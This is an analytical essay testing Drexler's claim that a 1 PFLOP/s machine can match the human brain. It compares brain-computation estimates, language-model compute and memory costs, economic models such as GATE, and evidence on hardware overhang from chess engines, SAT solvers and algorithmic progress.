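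The brain is made of slow, unreliable cells, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. Some of what those cells do may only compensate for these limits, so a computer would not need to copy it. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, though the brain is as poorly suited to sorting as it is to long multiplication. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Carlsmith's project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. The brain may also rely on chemical processes that happen readily in living tissue but take a lot of computing power to reproduce digitally.

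Drexler's conclusion is about the first broadly competent system, which may be far from the most efficient. Carlsmith's estimates can't be used to determine how inefficient that system will be, because he assumes suitable software.

### Kurzweil's estimate and brain emulation

In a 2005 book, Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations a second, cautiously rounding up from figures based on simulations of small parts of the brain. He got 10^14 from software that locates sounds and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. He also counted signals. He assumed that each of 10^14 connections could reset every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second, which gives about 10^16 events a second. Connections do not usually act that often, and with Carlsmith's spike rates the count would be 200 to 2,000 times lower. For a simulation detailed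 enough to preserve someone's personality, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event, or 10^19 a second.

Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated the cost of emulating a brain, which means running a working copy of it on a computer. The answer depends almost entirely on how much detail the copy includes:

- A model of groups of neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s.
- A model of individual neurons and their spikes needs 10^18.
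- A model of the electrical behaviour inside each cell needs 10^22.
- A model that also includes the cells' chemistry needs 10^25.
- A model of the random behaviour of single molecules needs 10^43.

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between individual spikes and cell chemistry, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. An emulation may also have to preserve a particular person's memories and character, which an AI system doing that person's job would not need to do. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power broadly capable AI needs, except perhaps if nobody finds a simpler way to build it.

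### The case for higher figures

Most of a neuron's input arrives on its dendrites, branching fibres that can produce their own spikes, so a neuron may do a good deal of computing before it fires. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how much, using a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from the cortex. They gave the simulated cell random inputs and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Simpler networks did poorly, but a seven-layer network succeeded, accounting for about 95% of the variation in voltage.

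Carlsmith calculated how much computation this network requires. For each simulated millisecond, the first layer performs 5.7 million multiply-adds and the other six layers together perform 3.4 million, or roughly 20 million FLOP in total. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. If all 100 billion neurons in the brain needed the same, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the capacity of two million of Drexler's machines. Even this may be too low, because it excludes learning and the original simulation may have left out something important.

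However, the network shows only that the amount of computation it uses is enough to predict the cell's behaviour. The team thought a much smaller network might do as well and released its data so that others could look for one. Nearly all the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, called NMDA. When the team removed its effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict the cell's behaviour.

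Predicting a cell is also harder than replacing it. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though nobody could use the hurricane as one. Likewise, a neuron's exact voltage at each millisecond may have little effect on what the person does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a real neuron directly by training it to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. If a single cell could learn this, it would be strong evidence that the simple models leave out most of what neurons do. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cell could learn such a task.

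Dario Amodei, then another of the project's advisers, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much they can compute. Dendrites branch like a tree, so inputs combine at a series of forks and cannot all interact freely with one another. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a firing rule that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own 10-FLOP rule first, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise by a factor of about 11.

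This argument works well if the simulation already processes every input at every time-step. Carlsmith's lower figures count computation only when a spike arrives, so if dendritic branches needed updating every millisecond, the total could be 100 or 1,000 times higher. He finds the single-neuron result suggestive, but prefers the simpler models because several experts expected a few extra units per neuron to be enough. Dendrites remain his largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing requires.

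A more recent argument for high figures is based on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose hardware with a trained model built permanently into it, for example in a block of patterned glass. As a reason to run enormous models this way, they note that the brain has about 10^14 synapses and that real neurons are much more complex than artificial ones. They consider it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence may require 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. The largest current models have about 10^12. The team does not claim to know whether future AI will need such large models.

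A system's rate of computation depends on how often it uses its parameters as well as how many it has. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model that used 10^15 parameters for every token and processed five tokens a second, about human reading speed, would need 10^16 FLOP/s. But many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and a synapse that receives a spike once every ten seconds is idle nearly all the time. A system could therefore have as many parameters as the brain has synapses and still need much less than 10^16 FLOP/s.

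Memory could be a bigger problem. At one byte each, 10^15 parameters take up a petabyte. Reading them all once over a connection that carries a trillion bits a second would take more than two hours. Wright and colleagues calculate that reading 10^18 parameters over the same connection would take 90 days. Ten of Drexler's machines could do the arithmetic for the smaller model, but holding the model and moving its parameters quickly enough might require many more.

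The weakest step in the synapse argument is inferring the size of the model from the complexity of neurons. If that complexity mostly helps a neuron stay alive and compensate for noise, an artificial system does not need a parameter for every detail. Even if the complexity is useful for computation, nobody has shown that reproducing its function takes ten times as many parameters as there are synapses rather than a tenth as many.

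### One machine and 1.7 million machines

The table converts each estimate into R, the number of brains that a 1 PFLOP/s machine would match. The last column shows how many brains 1.7 million such machines would match. The source for the 1.7 million figure is given below under "How many copies the available hardware can run". The row for Wright and colleagues assumes that the model uses all its parameters for each token and runs at five tokens a second.

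| Estimate | Capacity of a brain (FLOP/s) | R | Brains matched by the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, narrow tasks and retina | 10^12 to 10^14 | 10 to 1,000 | 17 million to 1.7 billion |
| Carlsmith, low end of range | 10^13 | 100 | 170 million |
| Moravec, retina | 10^14 | 10 | 17 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 1 | 1.7 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 | 1.7 million |
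| Kurzweil, main figure | 10^16 | 0.1 | 170,000 |
| AI Impacts, communication | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 0.003 to 0.1 | 5,000 to 190,000 |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 10^17 | 0.01 | 17,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual spikes | 10^18 | 0.001 | 1,700 |
| Kurzweil, personality | 10^19 | 0.0001 | 170 |
| Wright and colleagues, 10^15 to 10^21 parameters | 10^16 to 10^22 | 10^-7 to 0.1 | 0.17 to 170,000 |
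| Carlsmith, under 10% chance that more is required | 10^21 | 10^-6 | 1.7 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled to the brain | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^-7 | 0.85 |
| Landauer ceiling | 7 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.24 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | 10^-7 | 0.17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | 10^-10 | 0.00017 |

If matching a brain takes more than 10^15 FLOP/s, a single machine has less computing capacity than a brain, and Drexler's claim about per-machine capacity is false. Kurzweil's figure, the communication estimate and the upper half of Carlsmith's range are all above 10^15 FLOP/s. Drexler's conclusion that R is at least 10 requires a figure of 10^14 FLOP/s or less, which is within Carlsmith's range but below the amount he thinks is more likely than not to be enough.

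The fleet fails to match one brain only if the figure for the brain is above 1.7 × 10^21. That requires every neuron to take as much computation as the seven-layer network, or an AI system to copy the brain down to its electrical detail, or a model close to the largest size that Wright and colleagues mention. The Landauer ceiling is also above 1.7 × 10^21, but it shows only that physics does not rule out such high figures and gives no reason to expect them.

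If the brain's requirement falls between the two lines, the fleet's total capacity could be quite modest. It would match 17,000 people at 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, and 170 at 10^19. Carlsmith's probability of under 10% is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the requirement were just below 10^21, all 1.7 million machines together would have the capacity of about two people.

A low R in the table also does not prove that a machine is inferior to a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 FLOP/s, for instance, is the computing power needed to copy every spike, and a program that reached the same results in another way might need only a thousandth of that. To refute Drexler for a single machine, someone would have to show that the first broadly competent system could not run on 10^15 FLOP/s, and estimates based on the brain's mechanisms cannot show that. They cannot confirm his claim either,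 since the first system might use its hardware much less efficiently than a brain does.

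## Whether broad competence costs more than narrow competence

Premise 3 is about how quickly computing needs grow as a system does a wider range of work. In 2019 Drexler could test his argument only on programs that each did one thing, such as labelling photographs. A single language model now writes software, summarises documents and answers medical questions, so anyone who knows its size can calculate how much of a 1 PFLOP/s machine it uses to do this broader work.

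### Planning, memory and learning

A machine might need far more computation to organise a conference than to do any of the narrow tasks involved. An image classifier finishes its work in one pass through the network, but a conference organiser has to compare venues, remember what a speaker asked for two months ago, and rearrange the programme when that speaker falls ill. A machine may have to work through many possibilities to plan, discarding most of them. It has to store a long record and find the right part of it to remember what was said. Learning requires changing the network itself, which takes more computation than running it.

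Brains also have to plan, remember and learn, so premise 3 fails only if these abilities require proportionally more extra computation in a machine than in a brain. Drexler's measure can't be used to check this for learning, because it leaves out the formation of long-term memories. That omission is reasonable for a classifier, whose task never changes. But a new employee spends months learning how a particular office works, and a system that took over the job might have to do the same.

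When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he wrote that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. But he thought they strengthened his conclusion about hardware, because they extend the comparison from seeing, hearing and translating to more obviously cognitive tasks. He conceded that his method combines several fuzzy comparisons into a single number, but considered the conclusion robust.

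In the 2023 update, Drexler expects affordable systems to do human-level tasks at superhuman speed if the models are "suitably capable, well-optimized". The first broadly competent system may not be well optimised, so this claim is safer than the one in the original report, but less interesting.

### The calculation for a language model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. A layer that turns three numbers into two, for example, has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer performs about 12 operations. The same reasoning applies to a model with billions of parameters:

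FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The rule leaves out the arithmetic the model does to compare each token with earlier tokens in the text. This work grows with the length of the text. It adds little for a page or two, but in a standard design it can exceed all the other arithmetic when the text runs to a million tokens.

The rule counts active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed in October 2026, contains 128 subnetworks called experts. Only four of these, plus one expert that every token shares, work at each step (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported 49 billion active parameters for the preview. Mistral's documentation (2026) for the November general release lists 52 billion,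 out of 1.05 trillion. Either figure gives about 10^11 FLOP per token.

At ten tokens a second, Drexler's calculation becomes:

- Machine-task cost = 10^11 × 10 = 10^12 FLOP/s
- f_PFLOP = 10^12 / 10^15 = 10^-3
- R = f_INA / f_PFLOP = 0.1 / 10^-3 = 100, if the comparable human work takes a tenth of the brain's activity

Ten tokens a second is about seven and a half words, which is faster than people speak or read, so the assumed pace favors the human. The assumption that the work uses a tenth of the brain is a guess. Drexler allowed 1% of the brain for translation without any broader understanding of the text, and writing a report or finding a fault in a program presumably takes more. An R of 1 would mean that a brain could do the work with a thousandth of its activity, the equivalent of 100 million neurons.

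Drexler found the same R, 100, for image classification and translation. If the figures are right, a much broader system has the same advantage over a brain that the narrow systems of the 2010s had, as premise 3 predicts.

### A broad model and a narrow one on the same task

Translation allows a more direct comparison because narrow and broad systems can both do it. In Drexler's figures, Google's 2016 translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP per sentence. If a sentence has 25 tokens and its translation has another 25, Mistral Large 4 needs about 5 × 10^12 FLOP, or 50 times as much. With Drexler's f_INA of 1% for translation, that increase lowers R from 100 to 2.

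So a broad model can use more computation than a narrow one to do the same narrow job. Some of the extra computation probably improves the translations, and Mistral trained its model on more than 160 languages. But a developer doesn't have to use the broad model for every sentence. In Drexler's view of AI as a collection of services, the system would pass the sentence to a smaller program. He noted in 2023 that developers already adapt general models to particular jobs, and that the adapted models can be cheaper and more reliable.

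The design of Mistral Large 4 has a similar effect within a single model. Only about 5% of its parameters are active for any one token. Developers can therefore add knowledge by adding experts, which takes up more memory but need not increase the arithmetic per token. (The experts do not divide the work into neat subjects, as the departments of a company do.)

### How many tokens the work takes

The calculation assumes that the model gets as much done with one token as a person does in a tenth of a second, but it often gets less done. A model may use extra tokens to plan, writing out a long chain of intermediate steps, trying something that fails, and rereading the same files before its next attempt.

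Suppose a programmer takes three hours to fix a fault. At ten tokens a second, that is equivalent to 108,000 tokens. If the model uses 10.8 million tokens on the same fault, it uses 100 times as many as the programmer, and R falls from 100 to 1. The table shows R for other multiples and other values of f_INA.

| Tokens the model uses for each token's worth of human work | R if f_INA is 0.01 | R if f_INA is 0.1 | R if f_INA is 1 |
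|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

A multiple of 100 is plausible, because coding agents (models that carry out programming work over many steps) use millions of tokens on an average task in a comparison that Mistral published with the model's parameters. The token count probably overstates the computation, though, because much of what an agent reads at each step is text it has already read, and the operator can store the results of the earlier reading and skip most of the arithmetic. Mistral charges $0.07 per million tokens for stored text and $0.70 for new text.

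The multiple also changes as developers improve their models. During three weeks of further training after its preview, Mistral Large 4 improved its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41% while writing 30% fewer tokens. On a separate index of coding agents, it tied with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and used 47% fewer tokens per task. Mistral chose which results to publish, so these may be its best cases. They still show that a system can become more competent while using less computation, which would be surprising if harder work always required more.

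Mistral Large 4 is not among the strongest models. In blind comparisons, graders preferred code from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 78% of cases. Anthropic and the other leading developers do not disclose how many parameters their models use, so nobody outside these companies can repeat the calculation for the best systems. To change the answer, such a model would have to be large enough to bring R down to 1. With f_INA at a tenth and no extra tokens, a model that used a trillion parameters for every token would have an R of 5, and it would need five trillion to reach 1.

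### Memory bandwidth

All these values of R hold only if the machine performs arithmetic at full speed. In practice, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between memory and processor, limits how fast the machine generates text.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI developers use, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and costs around $40,000, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI by the research group Epoch AI. One chip is therefore equivalent to Drexler's reference machine. It can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip needs about 17 milliseconds to read the 52 billion active parameters for each token, and a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. When it generates a single stream of text, it therefore produces at most 58 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

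With a batch of 100 streams, the chip uses each parameter 100 times after reading it once. The arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds, which fits within the 17 milliseconds of reading, so total output rises to almost 6,000 tokens a second. The chip can do enough arithmetic to run either 1,000 streams at ten tokens a second or one stream at 10,000, but its memory bandwidth rules out the single fast stream.

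A model with experts makes this harder. Different streams need different experts, so a large batch has to read almost all 1.05 trillion parameters, not just 52 billion. The parameters don't fit on one H100, and the examples in the model's documentation all use eight graphics processors, according to news.at. Eight chips as fast as the H100, with enough memory to hold the model, would take about 44 milliseconds to read it once, which gives each stream 23 tokens a second. They would need about 3,400 streams to keep their arithmetic units busy, but each stream needs memory for a record of the text so far, so there may not be room for that many. With 300 streams, the eight chips produce about 6,900 tokens a second, and R falls from 100 to about 9.

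A model can read a prompt more efficiently than it can write an answer, because all the prompt's tokens are available at once and the chip can process them together, even for a single user. This is probably one reason Mistral charges three times as much for a token the model writes ($2.10 per million) as for a new token it reads, although both take about the same amount of arithmetic.

A machine that serves hundreds of streams therefore keeps much of its advantage over a brain, but it loses most of that advantage on a single urgent problem that cannot be divided. Engineers can speed up one stream by spreading the model over more chips, but this uses more hardware per token.

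### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it picks up during a job has to fit into its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Mistral Large 4 has a context of up to a million tokens. At ten tokens a second, that is about 28 hours of experience, so the context would be full before the end of an employee's first week. The model can keep notes and search them later, as people do, but having good notes is not the same as having learned the job.

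The model could instead be trained as it works. A common approximation, which Epoch AI uses in *GATE*, is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each item of data, while running the model takes 2. Training once on every token would therefore only triple the computation, reducing R from 100 to about 33. However, networks usually need many more examples than people do. If the model had to go over each experience 100 times to learn what a person learns from it once, the total computation would be about 300 times that of running the model alone, and R would be about 0.3.

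Individual learning would also interfere with batching, which works only because all the streams use the same parameters. If each copy changed its own parameters, the chip would have to read a separate set for every stream, and its arithmetic units would sit idle again. R would be about 0.6 even if the training required no computation, and each copy would need its own terabyte of memory. Engineers can avoid much of this by storing only a small set of changes for each copy. It is not known whether a small set is enough for everything a person learns in a year at work.

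Drexler's answer is to pool the learning. His example is self-driving cars, whose developers collect experience from many vehicles, train one system on all of it and send the result back to every car. Mistral's three weeks of extra training were similar, since every user of the new version benefits from them. If there are many copies, the computing power used for training can be tiny per copy. Pooling suits skills that many users need, such as programming, better than knowledge that only one office has.

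Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, were less hopeful about learning in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They point out that people take years or decades to acquire many skills, and learn them through feedback on successive attempts rather than by watching demonstrations. Assuming that the basic algorithms for AGI exist by 2043, they give a 40% chance that someone will also have found a way for such systems to learn faster than people. Slow learning would delay broad competence but would not necessarily make a finished system expensive to run.

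### Estimates that put the requirement far higher

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also dispute estimates of how much computation running AGI would take. They estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range. They say AGI might need less computation than a brain, because engineers face fewer constraints than evolution did, or more, because early versions of a technology are usually poor and chips have constraints of their own. They give an 80% probability that AGI's requirement falls within four orders of magnitude of the brain's.

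The range runs from 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s, so one AI worker would occupy between ten and ten billion of Drexler's machines. His claim about a single machine holds only if one worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s or less. That is below the range, which implies a probability of less than 20% for his claim, or less than 10% if values above and below the range are equally likely.

They combine this distribution with a hardware forecast. They estimate that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less efficient than brains in both cost and energy, and would improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. This gives a 16% chance that AGI will cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043, assuming the earlier steps in their forecast succeed.

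If the owner of an H100 recovers its $40,000 price in one year, and electricity is free, the chip costs about $4.60 an hour. At that rate, $25 an hour pays for about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. After a hundredfold improvement, it pays for 5 × 10^17, which is still at least 200 times too little for a brain by their estimate. For AGI to cost less than $25 an hour, it would have to need far less computing power than they believe a brain does. With Carlsmith's more-likely-than-not figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, $25 an hour would pay for about five brains at today's price. Most of the disagreement over cost therefore comes from the estimate of the brain's computing power, and little comes from the forecast for chips.

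Their headline figure of less than 1% is for AI systems that do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It also requires cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip production, and no major war or pandemic that derails progress. Expensive superhuman AI would not count, so the figure is not the probability that broadly capable AI will appear.

Epoch AI's estimate in *GATE* is more moderate. The economic model arranges all the tasks people do on a scale from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. The least computation needed to replace one worker on a task at position i is:

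FLOP per year = 10^(15 + 9i)

For the easy end, Epoch AI used a program that recognises printed characters. At about a million operations per character and 20 characters a second, it needs 6 × 10^14 FLOP a year, which they rounded up to 10^15. For the hard end, they started from Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and raised it by one to two orders of magnitude to 10^24 because they consider brains highly efficient. They allow for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction at both ends.

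The table converts the formula into FLOP/s and into the number of workers that one 1 PFLOP/s machine could replace.

| Position on the scale | FLOP/s for one worker | Workers per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 3 × 10^7 | 30 million |
| 0.5 | 10^12 | 1,000 |
| 0.83 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 1 (hardest) | 3 × 10^16 | 0.03 |

With these settings, Drexler is right about all but the hardest sixth of tasks. An AI that could do every task would need about 32 H100s, which would cost $1.3 million.

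The formula contradicts premise 3. Suppose that recognising characters takes a thousandth of a brain, the share Drexler used for labelling images, and that the whole brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. The machine then uses about 30,000 times less computation than the brain does on the easiest task, and about 30 times more on the hardest. From the easiest task to the hardest, the machine's computation therefore grows by a factor about a million times larger than the brain's. This result follows from Epoch AI's decision to put the hard end above the brain, which they describe as highly uncertain, and not from measurements of hard tasks.

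*GATE* contains a better argument against Drexler, which concerns systems that are only just able to do a task. The formula gives the minimum computing power needed to run a model that has had enough training. A model with less training can sometimes compensate by computing more each time it runs. Epoch AI assumes by default that if a task calls for ten times more training than the largest existing model has had, doing it will take 100 times the minimum computing power, and that this multiple can reach 100,000. The first system to manage the hardest tasks might therefore need 3,200 machines for each worker, or even 3.2 million, and the number would fall as developers trained larger models. Drexler's conclusion is about the first system, so this extra computing matters more to it than the eventual minimum.

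Software progress, however, reduces the physical computation needed. *GATE* measures computation in "effective" FLOP, so one physical operation counts for more as algorithms improve. Epoch AI starts the model in 2025 with software efficiency growing by 70% a year. If that continued, it would close a 30-fold gap in about five or six years.

### What the models of 2026 do and fail to do

At ten tokens a second, Mistral Large 4 uses 10^12 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the bottom of the main range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for AGI. Even if it needs 100 tokens for each token's worth of human work, it is still 100 times below that range. They could correctly reply that it falls short of doing nearly all valuable tasks. But for their range to hold, the tasks it can't do would have to need at least 100 times more computing power than the ones it can, and for the middle of their distribution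 to hold, at least a million times more.

Mistral Large 4 still fails at many programming tasks. It scores 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test by the company Cognition that assesses the quality of a program change from start to finish and whether the person in charge of the software would accept it. It scores 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both scores are the highest among the open models in Mistral's comparison. AI developers have worked particularly hard on programming, and neither test covers months of work on one project or learning an unfamiliar job.

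The reason the model fails matters for premise 3. If it lacks the right training, a better-trained model of the same size might succeed using the same computing power. The jump from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench in three weeks, with fewer tokens, fits this explanation. If the remaining tasks need much longer reasoning or much larger models, the steep rise in computation in *GATE* is closer to the truth. Mistral offers three reasoning modes and recommends the most thorough one for the hardest work, which suggests that computation does matter.

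Mistral Large 4's position on *GATE*'s scale does not settle the question either. Its 10^12 FLOP/s is what the formula assigns to a task exactly halfway along the scale, and it would be at about 0.72 if it processed 100 tokens for each token's worth of work. But Epoch AI does not say which real tasks belong at those points. Mistral Large 4 would use as much computation as *GATE* assigns to the hardest tasks only if replacing one person took about 300,000 tokens a second. Nobody has shown that any kind of human work needs that much, though it can't be ruled out for work that no machine has yet done.

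## Whether the hardware or the software comes first

Premise 4 says that hardware will be plentiful by the time the software arrives. Vernor Vinge gave an early reason to expect this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers were as powerful as a brain. The only exception he could see, a machine that thought very slowly, seemed far-fetched to him. But he also expected the software to be tricky to write, with "lots of false starts and experimentation". Because computers would keep improving, he expected them to be substantially more powerful than a brain by the time somebody got the software right.

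The size of the surplus depends on how long the false starts last. If computing power at a given price doubles every two years, a delay of four years after computers match the brain gives a fourfold surplus, and a delay of 20 years gives a surplus of about a thousandfold. The argument also depends on when computers match the brain, which researchers disagreed about. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in 10 to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more than people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

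### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, used the same idea to argue about how suddenly AI would change the world. They began with a forecast that Vinge, Moravec and others had made in various forms: cheap computers would exceed the brain's computing power within several decades, human-level software would follow within about two decades, and human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

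Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have fast computers without knowing how to write the software. Sandberg notes in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the work, that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. One explanation is that AI depends on rare ideas that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people do in ten years, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

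Shulman and Sandberg's own argument then goes as follows:

1. A working AI system achieves more with more hardware, because its owner can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.
2. Either hardware or software is the last thing missing before the first human-level AI.
3. If it is hardware, somebody builds the AI as soon as the largest machine they can afford is able to run it. That one system takes up the whole machine, and further copies have to wait for more hardware.
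4. If it is software, computers continue to improve after they have passed the brain. When the software finally works, its makers can run many copies of it at once.

They conclude that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early transition that at first goes only as fast as hardware grows, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first AI far faster than a person thinks. Sandberg considered the late transition dangerous because most societies would be unprepared for it after years of disappointing results.

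The transition could be both late and smooth if AI needs far more computation than most people think, although he also wrote that this combination is hard to argue for coherently. If the requirement were 10^21 FLOP/s rather than 10^15, computers would need another 20 doublings, or 40 years at one doubling every two years. AI would then come late, but hardware would still be the last requirement to be met, and copies would be scarce at first.

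### New chess programs on old computers

In chess, we can measure how far software lagged behind hardware. In a 2020 post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, the LessWrong user hippke asked how old a computer could be and still play like a world champion if it ran a modern program. Elo ratings predict how often one chess player will beat another. Garry Kasparov's was about 2,850 when the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

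Hippke simulated older computers by limiting the number of positions the chess program Stockfish 8 could search, then had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke used published speed tests to match each search limit to computers of a particular year. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a desktop processor from 1994, whereas Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built specially for chess.

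The follow-up post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used speeds measured by running Stockfish on old machines, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Chess programs for home computers didn't reach the same level until about 2006, so the hardware was ready roughly ten years before the software. Hippke puts the gap at a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

Some of the limitations make the gap look larger than it was. The simulated machines all had the same amount of memory, which was more than real computers of the early 1990s had. The gap also shrinks on very slow machines, where no program can do much. Slow hardware weakens Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, more than it weakens Stockfish. Hippke points out that if AGI depends on special chips or large amounts of memory, the world's older computers may be useless for running it. In that case, a surplus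 of general-purpose computers would not provide spare computing power for AI.

The chess result also supports Drexler less than it seems to. The ten-year gap appears only when a program from 2016 runs on a computer from 1997, but Drexler's conclusion is about the first competent software. The first program to beat the world champion needed a supercomputer close to the most powerful its makers could build, as in Shulman and Sandberg's third step. Home computers caught up within a decade, so the scarcity of computing power did not last long.

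The programmers of 1997 may also have had little reason to write a program like Stockfish 8. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano distinguishes software that is simply better from software that is better suited to larger machines. He proposed telling them apart by running new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. Hippke tried running an old program on new hardware in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became only eight times faster in those years, and that speedup closed 30 to 50% of the rating gap.

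In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared hardware and software progress by running SAT solvers on real machines. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a long logical formula true. The researchers gave old and new solvers 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group solved.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
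|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 106 | 195 |

New software solved 33 more problems on the old computer, and the new computer solved 20 more with the old software. Together they solved 122 more, compared with 53 for the two separate gains combined. The choice of problems probably accounts for some of this, since the set deliberately included many of middling difficulty. But programmers also write solvers to take advantage of newer processors. The 2019 software was partly written for 2019 computers, so it is misleading to assume that the older computers lacked only better software.

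### Software that developers find by spending computation

The main objection to premise 4 is that this dependence is much stronger in machine learning. Developers train a language model on large numbers of chips rather than writing its abilities by hand, and they use more chips to test ideas for the next one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed that breakthroughs have more often come from simple methods with a lot of computation than from knowledge that people built in. If so, software and hardware grow together, and developers use new chips as soon as they arrive, so no large stock of unused hardware builds up.

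*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. An earlier estimate was that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small model, separately and together, and measured how much more computation it then needed. At that scale, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient.

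Most of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. The most important is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If that trend continued up to the scale of training in 2023, the transformer would need about 350 times less. With the other changes, the total gain would be 3,360-fold. For someone with only 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation.

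This suggests a different reading of Vinge's false starts. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have trouble using better methods and might not even recognise them, because a method that is excellent at large scale can look ordinary at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training computation to use them, so capability stops rising if computation does. But it also raises the possibility that developers found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up, and might have found different ones if chips had been scarce.

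In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found that many important ideas took little computation to develop. He listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used in the original experiments. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Drexler's reference machine could do that much computation in about 11 hours at full speed. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. For innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the requirement is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

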